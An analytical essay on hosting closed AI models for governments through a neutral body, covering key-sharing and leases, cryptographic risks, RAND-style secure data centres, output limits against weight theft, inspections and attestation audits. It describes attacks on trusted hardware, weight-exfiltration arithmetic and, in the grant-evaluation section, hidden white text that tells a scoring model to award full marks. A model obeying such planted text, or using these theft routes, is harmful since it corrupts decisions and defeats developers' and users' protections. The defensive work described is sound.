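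A simple change to how the secret is split gives the developer a veto instead. The secret 11 can be written as 4 + 7. The developer keeps the 4, and the other four parties split the 7 so that any three of them can recover it. Nobody can then restart the model without the developer, so a government could end the service by sending the developer a single letter.

Every formula for who can decrypt the weights involves the same tradeoff. If a group that excludes the developer can decrypt them, the developer has lost full control of its model. If decryption always requires the developer, an order to the developer can cut users off.

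Separating the power to restart an approved program from the power to approve a new one can reduce the conflict. Each holder could keep its share of the key in its own TEE, running a program that sends the share only to machines whose measurements are on an approved list. Adding a measurement to the list would require both a quorum and the developer's signature. Three holders could then keep the existing service running without the developer, but they could not send the key to their own software.

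The developer would still depend on hardware in buildings that other people control. Three holders who each managed to open their own TEE could combine the shares however they liked. The ministries would also give up some control, because nobody could approve a corrected program without the developer's signature. If a serious flaw were discovered during a dispute, they would have to choose between running the flawed program and having no service.

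A developer that did not hold the key could still stop the model if it kept other means of doing so. Anthropic has suggested that a future loader might require a signature from a safety classifier before it runs a request. If that classifier ran on Anthropic's own servers, an order to Anthropic could stop the service by blocking each request, whoever held the key. A neutral host would want the classifier to run on its own machines, and the developer would want to know that nobody there could switch it off.

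### Keys that expire

A compromise is to give the host a key for a limited time. The program in the TEE would stop serving the model on a set date unless the developer renewed the key. The developer could decide not to renew, but it could not cut anyone off before that date.

When the lease ends, the program must erase both the key and the decrypted weights in GPU memory. If it deleted only the key, the model would keep running because the GPUs would still hold the decrypted weights. The developer needs to confirm from the source code and the reproducible build that the program will erase both.

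The length of the lease and the interval between renewals determine how much warning users get. If the developer extends a 60-day lease back to its full length every 30 days, at least 30 days always remain while renewals continue. The table compares this with other arrangements and with the nineteen days that Fable 5 was unavailable in June 2026. The comparison is illustrative and assumes that the developer stopped renewing on the day of the order.

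| Lease | Renewal | Time before the service stops | Would it have outlasted the nineteen days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Every day | Up to 1 day | No |
| 30 days | Every 30 days | Up to 30 days | Only if the last renewal was no more than 11 days old |
| 60 days | Every 30 days | 30 to 60 days | Yes |
| 180 days | Every 90 days | 90 to 180 days | Yes |

The delay that protects the ministries also applies when the developer has a good reason to shut the model down. If researchers found that the model could be tricked into writing working attacks on power stations, a 60-day lease might leave it available for that long. The host could switch off the machines immediately, and its rules should oblige it to do so when, for example, the auditor and two other holders agree there is an emergency. But the developer would have to rely on the host to follow those rules.

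A remote stop command is weaker protection against a host that refuses, because the host could fail to deliver it. Expiry needs no message, but it does need a reliable clock. If the program takes the time from the host's machine, the host can set the clock back and extend the lease indefinitely. The program could request the signed time from several outside parties and stop if it got no answer, but a long network failure would then also interrupt the service.

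An expiring key offers no protection once somebody has copied the weights out of the TEE, because the copy will still work after the key expires. A lease also would not exempt the host from an order like that of June 2026, so it would work best alongside a US licence with a notice period at least as long as the lease. The ministries could then lawfully use those weeks to move their most important work to another model.

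The 60-day lease seems the most plausible bargain of the arrangements here. It would have covered the one real interruption on record, and it limits the developer's loss of control to two months as long as the hardware stays secure. A ministry that could not switch models within 30 days would need a longer lease, and a developer of a model with dangerous abilities would probably refuse even this one.

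### What the cryptography findings of late 2026 mean for stored weights

All of these arrangements assume that nobody can decrypt the stored file without the key. Two announcements at the end of 2026, about different kinds of cryptography, bear on that assumption.

On 30 November Anthropic published an attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind the main standards for resisting future quantum computers. These standards include ML-KEM, which delivers keys, and ML-DSA, which signs messages. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers who saw the results early, the attack needs vastly more computation against these standards than the best earlier attacks. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break their smallest versions. The panel expects the attack to improve but does not know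 whether it will ever become practical. NIST (2026) also assessed the results and remains confident in its standards.

The other announcement is more worrying for systems already in use. On 2 December, American security agencies disclosed that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in some current cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as saying that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days after the disclosure, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the post-quantum standards are unaffected and brought forward the migration of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

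Neither the agencies nor the companies named the vulnerable methods. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, inferred them in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* from a list of methods that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to look for. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are common in secure web connections, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already included the larger keys it now recommends. Both would speed up the move to post-quantum methods, and a neutral host can do the same without knowing which of them is right.

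The weights file is in the least danger. Developers normally encrypt large files with a symmetric cipher such as AES, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt and does not depend on elliptic curves. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES-128 that uses seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages and affects no deployed system.

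The weak point is the small message that carries the weight key to the TEE. The design encrypts the message with a temporary public key and sends it through an encrypted connection, but both layers of encryption may currently use elliptic curves. Someone who recorded the message and copied the encrypted weights could wait until breaking both layers became practical, then recover the key and decrypt the weights. The host is well placed to do this because it stores the encrypted weights and carries the message. A developer that cannot trust the host therefore has to assume that the message has been recorded.

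Changing the keys later would not help, because the recording would still contain the old ones. Matishak and Martin report the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. The harm depends on how long the secret keeps its value. A model may fall far behind the best open-weight models within a few years, though it would keep any dangerous abilities. The ministries' prompts travel to the TEE in a similar way, and one containing a report on a disease outbreak or a list of informants could remain sensitive for decades, so the users may have more to lose from recordings than the developer.

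Fixing key delivery mostly requires new software. Valsorda recommends doing this first, because attackers can record the key exchange now and break it later. CIRG advises choosing the highest security level an application can support and combining methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. The most widely available combination pairs ML-KEM with a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda is right about those curves, the curve adds little protection, and the developer would be relying almost entirely on ML-KEM's lattice mathematics.

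Signatures are harder to replace. An attacker who could forge the hardware's signature could present an ordinary computer as a genuine TEE and receive the weight key from the service. The forgery would work from the day it became practical, though it would not expose old recordings. The signing keys are inside the chips, and the host can't always change the method they use. Anthropic planned to base its attestations on a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that measures what a computer loads as it starts. Garrett (2026) explains in *What do we do with keys?* that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA, an older public-key method, and the 256-bit curve P-256.

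Garrett adds that physically extracting a key from a TPM probably costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. For someone with physical access to the machine, an attack on P-256 that cost more than this would not be the cheapest way in. But it would let remote attackers forge the signature, which they could not do before. A host with older machines could reduce the risk by keeping the key-release service offline and connecting it only for servers that its staff had identified in person, so that a forged attestation alone would not be enough to obtain the key.

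The timetable for replacing quantum-vulnerable cryptography affects what a new host should buy. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan in October. The plan has federal milestones of 2030 for key delivery and 2031 for signatures, and ends the use of older public-key methods after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). About five weeks later NIST promised a faster schedule, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). These dates would not bind a body in Geneva, but if it bought servers in 2027 and used them for five years, it would still be running them in 2032, after the present milestone for signatures. Before signing a contract, it should ask each chip manufacturer which signature method the attestations use and whether an update can change it.

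The body should also expect to change methods more than once. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines crypto agility as the ability to replace algorithms while keeping a system secure and running. In this design, a new algorithm in the loader changes the loader's measurement. The parties then have to inspect the code again, repeat the build and approve the new measurement before any machine can restart with the new loader. If the developer is still willing to sign, a quorum that has practised this can respond to the next discovery in days.

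## Physical security: RAND's secure inference data centre

In 2025 researchers from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham showed that someone who can open a server can defeat confidential computing. They built a device for less than 50 euros and used it to extract protected data from Intel and AMD servers. They warn that maintenance staff or a government's surveillance programme could do the same without leaving a trace. Software updates cannot easily fix the weakness, because it lies in the design of the hardware.

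The other team, from Purdue University and Georgia Tech, attacked newer machines. According to SecurityWeek, its method can extract secret keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with those keys can make an unprotected machine pass the attestation check, which also defeats the confidential mode of NVIDIA's GPUs.

The manufacturers do not promise to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. A host can't rely on exceptions to this policy, although AMD sometimes makes them. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces updates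 from December 2025 against another attack that needs physical access.

For the Geneva body from the earlier examples, a forged attestation would defeat most of the key-release design, including the expiry date on a leased key. The developer's protection would then depend on who had physical access to the machines.

### Five levels of attacker

RAND's five security levels describe how strong an attacker a system should be able to stop. To define them, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building.

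| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist who tries the same attack on everybody |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | A capable hacker group on a low-priority job |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hackers | An operation of a kind that an intelligence agency can run over 100 times a year |
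| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A project lasting years to steal one particular model |

For the last row, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion.

The lower levels are better supported than the upper ones, because RAND's experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do but disagreed more about states, whose best operations rarely become public. The levels measure only how well a system resists theft of the weights, not whether it keeps prompts secret or stays online.

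RAND assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. It warns that protecting models will be considerably harder in countries whose intelligence services use the state's powers against domestic targets. A neutral host faces this problem from several states, because the one where it is based can send in the police and the other members can ask for jobs, visits and inspections. Developers who use the host would therefore have good reason to demand SL4 or SL5 for any model they would not want a state to steal.

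### The August 2026 design

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a building for SL5 that only runs finished models. The designers started from what the service needs and left out everything else. Comer and Young (2026) presented this method in March in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They listed the steps of running a model, cut every step and feature they could, and then decided what each remaining part was allowed to do. They concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre improves its security only to a limited extent. Comer works at RAND, and the design choices on their slides closely match those in the later report.

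| Measure | What it involves | Threat it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separated zones | For example, the computers that receive requests are apart from those that hold the weights | An intruder in one part moving on to the next |
| One-way data links | Each link carries data in a single direction | Remote control of the machines, and leaks back along the same link |
| Fixed software | The machines run one approved set of programs | A malicious update, or a program that an intruder installs |
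| Few staff on site | Most work happens without anyone entering | Bribed or threatened employees, and physical attacks on the chips |
| Controlled deliveries | The site restricts and checks what comes in | Tampered hardware and hidden devices |
| Formal verification | Engineers prove mathematically that a critical part follows its specification | Flaws that testing misses |

An ordinary network connection carries signals both ways even when a computer is only downloading, because the receiver has to confirm what arrived. An intruder can use this return path to steal data. The one-way links, called data diodes, have a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so there is no return path. Inference needs at least two of these links, one for prompts going in and one for answers coming out, with strict rules for what each may carry.

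Formal verification is well suited to those rules. Testing covers only the inputs somebody tried, while a proof covers every input the specification describes. For example, engineers might prove that the component on the outgoing link never forwards a message in the wrong format. Such proofs are practical only for small, simple components, which is another reason to strip out features. A proof also can't help if somebody swaps the component, so the site still has to control deliveries. RAND's 2024 report mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

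Keeping people out makes repairs harder. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) report in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. A neutral host would be far smaller. As an illustration, if it lost one server a week and let technicians in once a month, it would need about five spares to keep its full capacity between visits.

RAND says that proven technologies are enough to build such a site today. It recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes, so the evidence that the parts work together still comes from engineering analysis rather than from running a site.

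### A limit on outgoing data

According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), weights are unusually easy to defend for such a valuable secret because they fill terabytes. Nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, and sending them out secretly is hard.

A hardware limit on outgoing data takes advantage of this, and RAND includes one from SL4 upwards. The device lets only a fixed amount of data leave each day, whatever the software behind it tries to send. In the running example, the weights fill 2 TB. If the Geneva body lets out 1 GB a day:

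2,000 GB ÷ 1 GB a day = 2,000 days, or about five and a half years.

A thief who took over every computer inside on the first day would need that long to send out the whole model, even if the link carried no ordinary answers. Thiergart and colleagues value the limit because it works even if nobody notices the theft. It also suits a neutral host, because the device counts bytes without reading them and so works just as well when only the ministries can decrypt the answers.

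The real margin would be smaller, because a thief could compress each parameter from one byte to half a byte and finish the theft in 1,000 days. Extra sites reduce the margin too. A host with four sites in different countries would be harder to shut down, but a thief inside all four could take a quarter of the file from each, which would cut the theft from 2,000 days to 500. To restore the original margin, each site would have to limit what it sends out to a quarter of a gigabyte a day.

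Thirty ministries would stay well under the limit if they wanted only text. A 300-word answer is about 400 tokens, by RAND's ratio of four tokens to three words, and takes up roughly 2 KB. One gigabyte holds 500,000 such answers, or more than 16,000 a day for each ministry.

A busy public service would exceed this limit. Its limit would have to be at least as large as its legitimate traffic, and a thief could use that whole allowance to copy the model out. The illustration below keeps the model at 2 TB and sets the limit equal to each service's daily traffic.

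| Daily use | Outgoing data | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 short answers | 1 GB | 2,000 days |
| 500,000 programming tasks of 100 KB each | 50 GB | 40 days |
| 100 million short answers | 200 GB | 10 days |
| 500,000 images of 2 MB each | 1,000 GB | 2 days |

A service with 100 million answers a day would have to detect the theft within ten days, although the limit was supposed to make such detection unnecessary. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the model being much larger than the output that has to leave, and that a site where this isn't true needs other controls. They also suggest ways to save capacity, such as deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before the answer leaves, or analysing large results inside and sending out only the conclusion.

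If the device spread 1 GB evenly over the day, it would let out about 11.6 KB a second, enough for five or six short answers. Even with only thirty ministries, some officials would have to wait if every ministry sent requests at once, as might happen in an emergency. The host could allow short bursts within the daily total, which would not help the thief much over 2,000 days.

The limit gives small secrets almost no protection. At 11.6 KB a second, a 20 KB confidential report could leave in under two seconds. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adds that a few lines of code can reveal some of the methods behind a model. The most dangerous small secret is the 32-byte key that decrypts the weights, because a thief who already had the encrypted weights would need nothing else. The Anthropic and Pattern Labs design allows the encrypted weights to be kept in ordinary cloud storage, but the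 host should keep every copy behind the same kind of limit.

A customer can also train a weaker imitation of the model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Those answers leave the building legitimately. The limit restricts how many a customer can collect, but it doesn't show whether a ministry that uses the model heavily is copying it.

### What to arrange years in advance

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. It consulted security staff from developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, though their help does not imply endorsement. The first revision of its standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, covers only the work that an organisation must start years in advance.

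The site comes first because shielding is difficult to add to a finished building. The standard borrows from American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken enclosure, normally without windows. Shielding stops radio signals from escaping, and filters on the power supply stop changes in electricity use from revealing information about the computations to outsiders. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors. Wireless devices are not allowed inside.

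Hardware takes even longer, since a buyer who wants a new security feature has to ask for it before the manufacturer finishes designing the chip. The standard requires accelerators that themselves block access from the rest of the server, and that resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs do not meet the first requirement, because they still rely on the main processor's TEE. A Geneva body that bought a few dozen servers would be unlikely to persuade NVIDIA to redesign a chip. It would have to buy what larger customers had asked for, and rely on its guards and locks in the meantime.

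Staffing also takes time, because the organisation has to build a vetting programme before it can hire. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present in the protected rooms, and everyone else needs an escort. The organisation rescreens people with the highest clearance every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against this kind of attacker and suggest organisations may need a government's help. They have not settled how to screen people who aren't American citizens to the same standard.

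Government vetting would be awkward for a neutral host, because that government could decide who worked there. The two-person rule would partly solve this if the Geneva body always paired technicians from rival states, since each would have a reason to report the other. The pairing would be less useful against a privately bribed technician or two states that secretly cooperated.

The standard does not suit a neutral host as it stands. It is mainly meant to protect a developer whose models are close to automating AI research, so it forbids any connection to an outside network and any publicly accessible component. It also forbids linking machines at different sites if they have access to the weights. Any transfer larger than the outgoing limit must be physically carried on encrypted disks.

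NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, covers data centres that do serve outside users. It divides their computers into computing, storage, access and management zones. The access zone, which contains the gateway that receives requests, faces the most threats. In the management zone, the draft flags a small chip on each server that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. An attacker who controls that chip can work beneath the operating system, where ordinary security software may not detect them. RAND's design largely avoids this problem by having no remote administration, but an online host would have to guard the management zone as carefully as the gateway.

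Guo and Tomlinson also describe a "trust dilemma" between users, model owners and operators, all of whom a neutral host has to satisfy. They recommend confidential computing and continuous monitoring whose results users and exporters could see. They also advise operators to log requests and answers to detect distillation, but a host that isn't allowed to read prompts can't do this in the ordinary way. The draft leaves the site, the building, the supply chain and the staff to a companion effort, so a host that followed only SP 800-239 would remain open to the attacks of 2025.

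### A host with two tiers

RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its data centre unsuitable for general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Comer and Young planned for a service that is sometimes unavailable and whose users can tolerate delay. A shared host's many remote users expect an answer in seconds and the newest model within weeks of its release. The host's main selling point is continuity, which RAND was most willing to sacrifice.

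The host could split its service in two. For example, the Geneva body could keep an ordinary online service for everyday work and build a small site modelled on RAND's design for a few specialised tasks.

| | Online tier | Secure tier |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Open-weight models, and closed ones whose theft would do limited harm | A closed model with dangerous abilities |
| Users | All thirty ministries | A few approved teams, such as national cyber-defence units |
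| Time to an answer | Seconds | Minutes or hours |
| Software and model updates | Within days | Four planned deliveries a year |
| Outgoing data | Enough for normal demand | 1 GB a day |
| Physical protection | A guarded building and commercial confidential computing | RAND's full design |

A health ministry would summarise its reports in the online tier. A cyber-defence unit examining its national power grid's software would send the code to the secure tier in the evening and collect the findings the next morning.

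The host must not run the same closed model in both tiers, because a spy would steal it from the less secure one. To choose a tier for each model, the developer would have to judge how much harm its theft could do. Developers might disagree with the ministries about this, because the models that are most dangerous if stolen are often the most useful.

Running two tiers also costs more than running one service of the same size. Each tier needs its own spare servers, trained staff and approved software, and the host can't move an idle server from the online tier to the secure one without repeating the delivery checks. Safety fixes would also reach the secure tier more slowly, because its software stays fixed between deliveries. Anthropic had a new classifier for Fable 5 within eighteen days of the June order, but a secure tier with four deliveries a year might wait three months for a similar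 one. The host could make an emergency delivery, but that would mean opening the building's defences another time. A delay would do less harm in the secure tier than online, because the secure tier would have only a few users and the host would know who they were.

The secure tier is worth building only if a developer will license a model to it that the developer would refuse to license to the online tier. Otherwise, the body would be paying for SL5 protection around models that ministries could use more conveniently elsewhere. The body should get a developer's commitment before construction begins.

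### Who may inspect the site

Under the SL5 standard, the organisation's own chief of security or site manager certifies the building. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with a government's approval. For a neutral host it probably would not, because the thirty ministries would be relying on certification by the organisation they wanted to check. Approval by the Swiss or American government alone would satisfy some members and alarm others.

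Several parties would want their own inspectors. The developer's inspectors would check whether anyone could copy the weights, and the ministries' inspectors would check whether anyone could read their prompts. The Commerce Department might also demand access as a condition of supplying chips, since its deal with Qatar provides for American monitoring. But every inspector is another person with physical access, and a visitor left unwatched at an open server for a few minutes might prepare an attack with something like the 50-euro device.

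The safest time for a thorough inspection is before the weights arrive. Inspectors from every member could open any cabinet and take away randomly chosen servers to dismantle, since the machines would contain no secrets yet. Thiergart and colleagues recommend similar checks on a sample of accelerators, and X-rays of critical parts. Afterwards the inspectors would jointly seal the rooms. For later visits, the host would erase the weights and keys from the machines to be inspected, let the inspectors in as a group, and replace the seals before the key-release service supplied the key again. Each visit would interrupt part of the service, so the members would have to agree on how many to allow.

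Remote checks could reduce the number of visits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has studied how parties that distrust one another could monitor a data centre. In MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the site commits in advance to a record of its computations. The system checks a random sample of them by repeating the work on different kinds of trusted hardware, and physical monitoring guards against cheating. This would provide evidence of what the machines had computed, but somebody would still have to check the monitoring equipment. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* likewise says that inspectors have to check for tampering with shielding and jammers added to an existing building. MIRI does not expect the cost of the components to be the obstacle.

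An inspection agreement also has to cover uninvited entry. If the local police could enter with a warrant and remove a running server, the seals would show the intrusion but not prevent it. The host would need legal inviolability for its premises and a way to erase the keys before anyone could force two interlocking doors.

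## Proving which model answered: attested grant evaluation and audits of hosts

A ministry that sends a request to the Geneva body can't see which model answers it, even if guards and sealed rooms keep the weights inside the building. The body might switch to a cheaper model to save money or cope with heavy demand, or a technician might load last year's version after a repair. To rely on the answer, the ministry needs evidence for four separate claims.

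| Claim | What could happen if only this claim were false |
|---|---|
| The machine is running approved software | A modified program copies the prompts |
| The software loaded weights with a given hash | The approved program runs a smaller model |
| Those weights produced this answer | The right model is in memory, but another model wrote the answer or somebody edited it |
| The hash belongs to the model that the developer tested and described | Every hash matches, but the developer tested a different version |

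Ordinary attestation supports only the claim about software. In the Anthropic and Pattern Labs design, the hardware measures the generic loader before the loader reads any weights, so the measurement is the same whether the loader then runs a model with 2 trillion parameters or 8 billion. The developer has some control over which model runs through the decryption key, but the ministry can't observe the key exchange.

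The loader can cover the weights by hashing them as it reads them and putting the hash in a signed statement. The ministry then relies on a reproducible build and on the loader's source code, which shows that the program hashes the same weights it uses. The developer must publish a separate hash for each version it allows, including compressed ones.

Even an honest service may use more than one model. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, so proof that Fable 5 was in memory would not have shown which of the two wrote a particular answer. Proving which model wrote it requires a record linking the answer to the weights that produced it.

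### A public body with a secret model

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designs such a record for an agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals, with a human panel making the decisions. If applicants knew the model and the scoring rubric, they could tailor their proposals to score well. But applicants may contest a decision, and an auditor must be able to confirm that the agency followed its declared policy.

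The design works as follows:

1. The agency signs and publishes a reference manifest, a list of hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software. It stores the manifest in a public log, so it can't quietly change the policy afterwards.
2. When a proposal arrives, the agency hashes the original file. It then converts the file to plain text, removes hidden content and hashes the result. It also records anything suspicious, such as white text on a white page that tells the model to award full marks.
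3. A TEE starts, and the hardware signs a measurement that covers the model, rubric, template and software. A verifier independent of the agency compares it with the manifest.
4. The program in the TEE combines the rubric and the cleaned proposal into a prompt, runs the model, and hashes both the prompt and the evaluation.
5. The program signs a bundle containing the evaluation, the hashes, the attestation and a timestamp from an outside service. The agency adds the bundle to a log that reveals later changes or deletions.

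The program signs with a temporary key that it created inside the TEE, and the attestation covers that key.

| Item | What stays secret | What others can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model, rubric and prompt template | Their contents | Their hashes, in the published manifest |
| Original proposal | Its contents, except from the agency and the applicant | Its hash, in the bundle |
| Cleaned proposal | Its contents | Its hash, with a report of what the cleaning found |
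| Full prompt | Its contents, because they include the rubric | Its hash, in the bundle |
| Evaluation | Nothing from those who hold the bundle | The full text and its hash |

An applicant who receives the bundle can check that the hardware's signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the measurement matches the manifest. The applicant can also check that the hashes of their own file and the evaluation match those in the bundle, and that the timestamp comes from a trusted service and is earlier than the complaint.

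The applicant can't recompute the hash of the full prompt without the rubric, though an auditor with access to the rubric could. The cleaning also happens outside the TEE, so the applicant's five checks would still pass if the agency deleted a paragraph while cleaning. Bicakci relies on an auditor to confirm that the cleaning followed fixed rules.

The checks would also miss an agency that ran the evaluation five times and kept the lowest score. A language model can give a different answer each time, and every run would produce a valid bundle. The log exposes a deleted entry but not a bundle the agency never entered. If the program numbered each evaluation it signed, and the log recorded every restart, a missing number would reveal the discarded run.

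The design would suit a neutral host because it lets the developer and the ministry keep secrets from each other. The developer would supply hashes of the weights, the ministry would hold the prompt, and the signed bundle would link the hashes to the prompt. Bicakci reports no measurements of the slowdown and advises agencies to measure it on their own systems.

### One signature for eight answers

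Signing every answer separately in hardware would be slow for a busy host. A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one, so a single hardware signature can cover a whole batch of answers.

Suppose that eight officials ask questions at about the same time. For each official, the program in the TEE hashes the prompt, the answer and the hash of the weights together. The eight results are H1 to H8. The program then combines them in pairs:

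- H1 and H2 give H12, H3 and H4 give H34, H5 and H6 give H56, and H7 and H8 give H78.
- H12 and H34 give H1234, and H56 and H78 give H5678.
- H1234 and H5678 give the root, which is the only hash that the hardware signs.

The official whose result is H3 receives the answer, the signed root and three other hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The official's computer then does the following:

1. It hashes its own prompt, the answer and the weights' hash to get H3.
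2. It combines H3 with H4 to get H34.
3. It combines H12 with H34 to get H1234.
4. It combines H1234 with H5678 and compares the result with the signed root.

If somebody changed a word of the answer on the way, H3 and every hash calculated from it would be different. The three hashes take up 96 bytes. Each doubling of the batch adds one more hash, so a batch of a million answers needs 20, or 640 bytes.

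This official also holds H4, a hash that comes from a colleague's question. If the question were easy to guess and the answer were "yes" or "no", the official could hash both possibilities and see which matched H4. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) prevent this by adding a salt, a random value that makes guessing impractical, before hashing.

The hardware can't sign the root until the batch is complete, so the proof may arrive after the answer. This delay wouldn't matter to an auditor, but it might matter to an official who has to act immediately, so the host could use smaller batches for urgent work.

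### What the proofs cost

Duddu and He built a working system that signs separate statements for the weights, each input and each answer. The statement for an answer includes the other two, so nobody can replace the weights or the input afterwards without invalidating the answer's statement. They tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on an Intel server with one NVIDIA H100 and up to six parties at a time.

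| Step | How often | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the weights | Once, at start-up | 58 to 68 seconds |
| Sign with the hardware | For each batch | 0.02% to 0.18% of running time |
| Sign with a key inside the TEE | For each statement, after the hardware has attested the key once | 0.001% to 0.014% of running time |

The percentages are low partly because the system is slow. A second model takes 8.6 seconds to check each answer for leaked secrets. In the application that compares the parties' private lists, hashing and hardware signing together took 6 to 11 milliseconds per party, and signing with the key inside the TEE reduced this to about half a millisecond. Even 11 milliseconds adds little to an answer that takes seconds to write.

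Hashing the weights would be a bigger problem for a frontier model. If the smaller models used two bytes per parameter, the system hashed 16 GB in about 58 seconds. At the same speed, the 2 TB example model would take:

2,000 GB ÷ 16 GB × 58 seconds = 7,250 seconds, or about two hours.

The host would lose those two hours at every restart, which would also make frequent key checks less practical. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method that cuts the data into pieces, hashes them all at once on the GPU, and then hashes the list of results. A host could hash its weights in the same way, as long as the developer calculated the published hash using the same pieces.

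### Re-running a sample of answers

Every proof described so far depends on a TEE. An attacker could forge any of them by extracting the hardware's signing keys, as the researchers did in 2025. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this by proving mathematically that a computation was correct, without revealing the weights. But Jin and colleagues cite a system that takes up to 15 minutes to prove one token from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 400-token answer would take up to 100 hours.

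An auditor can instead pick a few past answers at random, repeat the work on a trusted machine and compare the results. Suppose the host uses the wrong model for a fraction f of its answers. One random check misses the substitution with probability 1 − f. If the auditor makes n independent checks, all of them miss it with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of catching the host is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

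With f = 5% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.95^100 = 1 − 0.006, or 99.4%.

| Share of answers from the wrong model | Chance of catching it with 100 checks | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.997% | 44 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 90 |
| 1% | 63.4% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 4,603 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many answers the host produces, so auditing a large service can take little work. The formula assumes that the host can't predict which answers the auditor will pick and can't change its records once the auditor has chosen.

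Each ministry should also audit its own answers. If the Geneva body cheated on 5% of one ministry's requests, and all thirty ministries sent equal numbers of requests, only 0.17% of all answers would be affected. An auditor who checked 100 answers from the whole service would have a 15% chance of noticing, while the ministry would have a 99.4% chance if it checked 100 of its own.

### The March 2026 scheme for closed models

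A ministry can't re-run a closed model itself because it doesn't have the weights. Jin and colleagues designed a scheme called AFTUNE for this situation. The host runs the model on ordinary GPUs without a trusted execution environment (TEE), and uses a TEE on its CPU only for audits.

A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer passes a set of numbers to the next. AFTUNE groups the layers into blocks. For each request, the host saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends hashes of them to the customer. The customer can later pick any block to check. The TEE loads only that block's weights, which the customer never sees. It confirms that the saved numbers match the hashes, repeats the block's calculation and reports whether the results agree.

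Each block's output has to match the next block's input, so checks on separate blocks can be linked into a chain. The chain starts from a hash of the weights, which the developer publishes before it signs any contract. The developer therefore can't prepare a special version for one customer.

Jin and colleagues ran AFTUNE on two language models with different block sizes. The TEE had only 16 GB of memory.

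| Model | Slowdown when answering | Data saved per request | Time to check one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% to 14% | 0.8 to 3.8 MB | 6 to 13 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% to 15% | 0.9 to 3.2 MB | 18 to 27 seconds |

If the host replaces the whole model, a customer can detect it by checking any block. Smaller changes are harder to detect. For fine-tuning, Jin and colleagues calculate that a customer who checks half the blocks would detect a change to 10% of the parameters in a single step 50% of the time if each block has four layers, and 75% of the time if each has two.

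AFTUNE doesn't keep anything secret from the host, whose GPUs hold both the weights and the prompts in readable form. It is therefore better suited to a ministry checking a developer that runs its own model than to the Geneva body. It could also help with chips that have no TEE, which reportedly included Google's TPUs in 2025. At 500,000 requests a day, the host would store roughly 0.4 to 1.9 TB of data daily, even for these small models. Because that data is derived from users' prompts, the host would have to protect it as carefully as the prompts.

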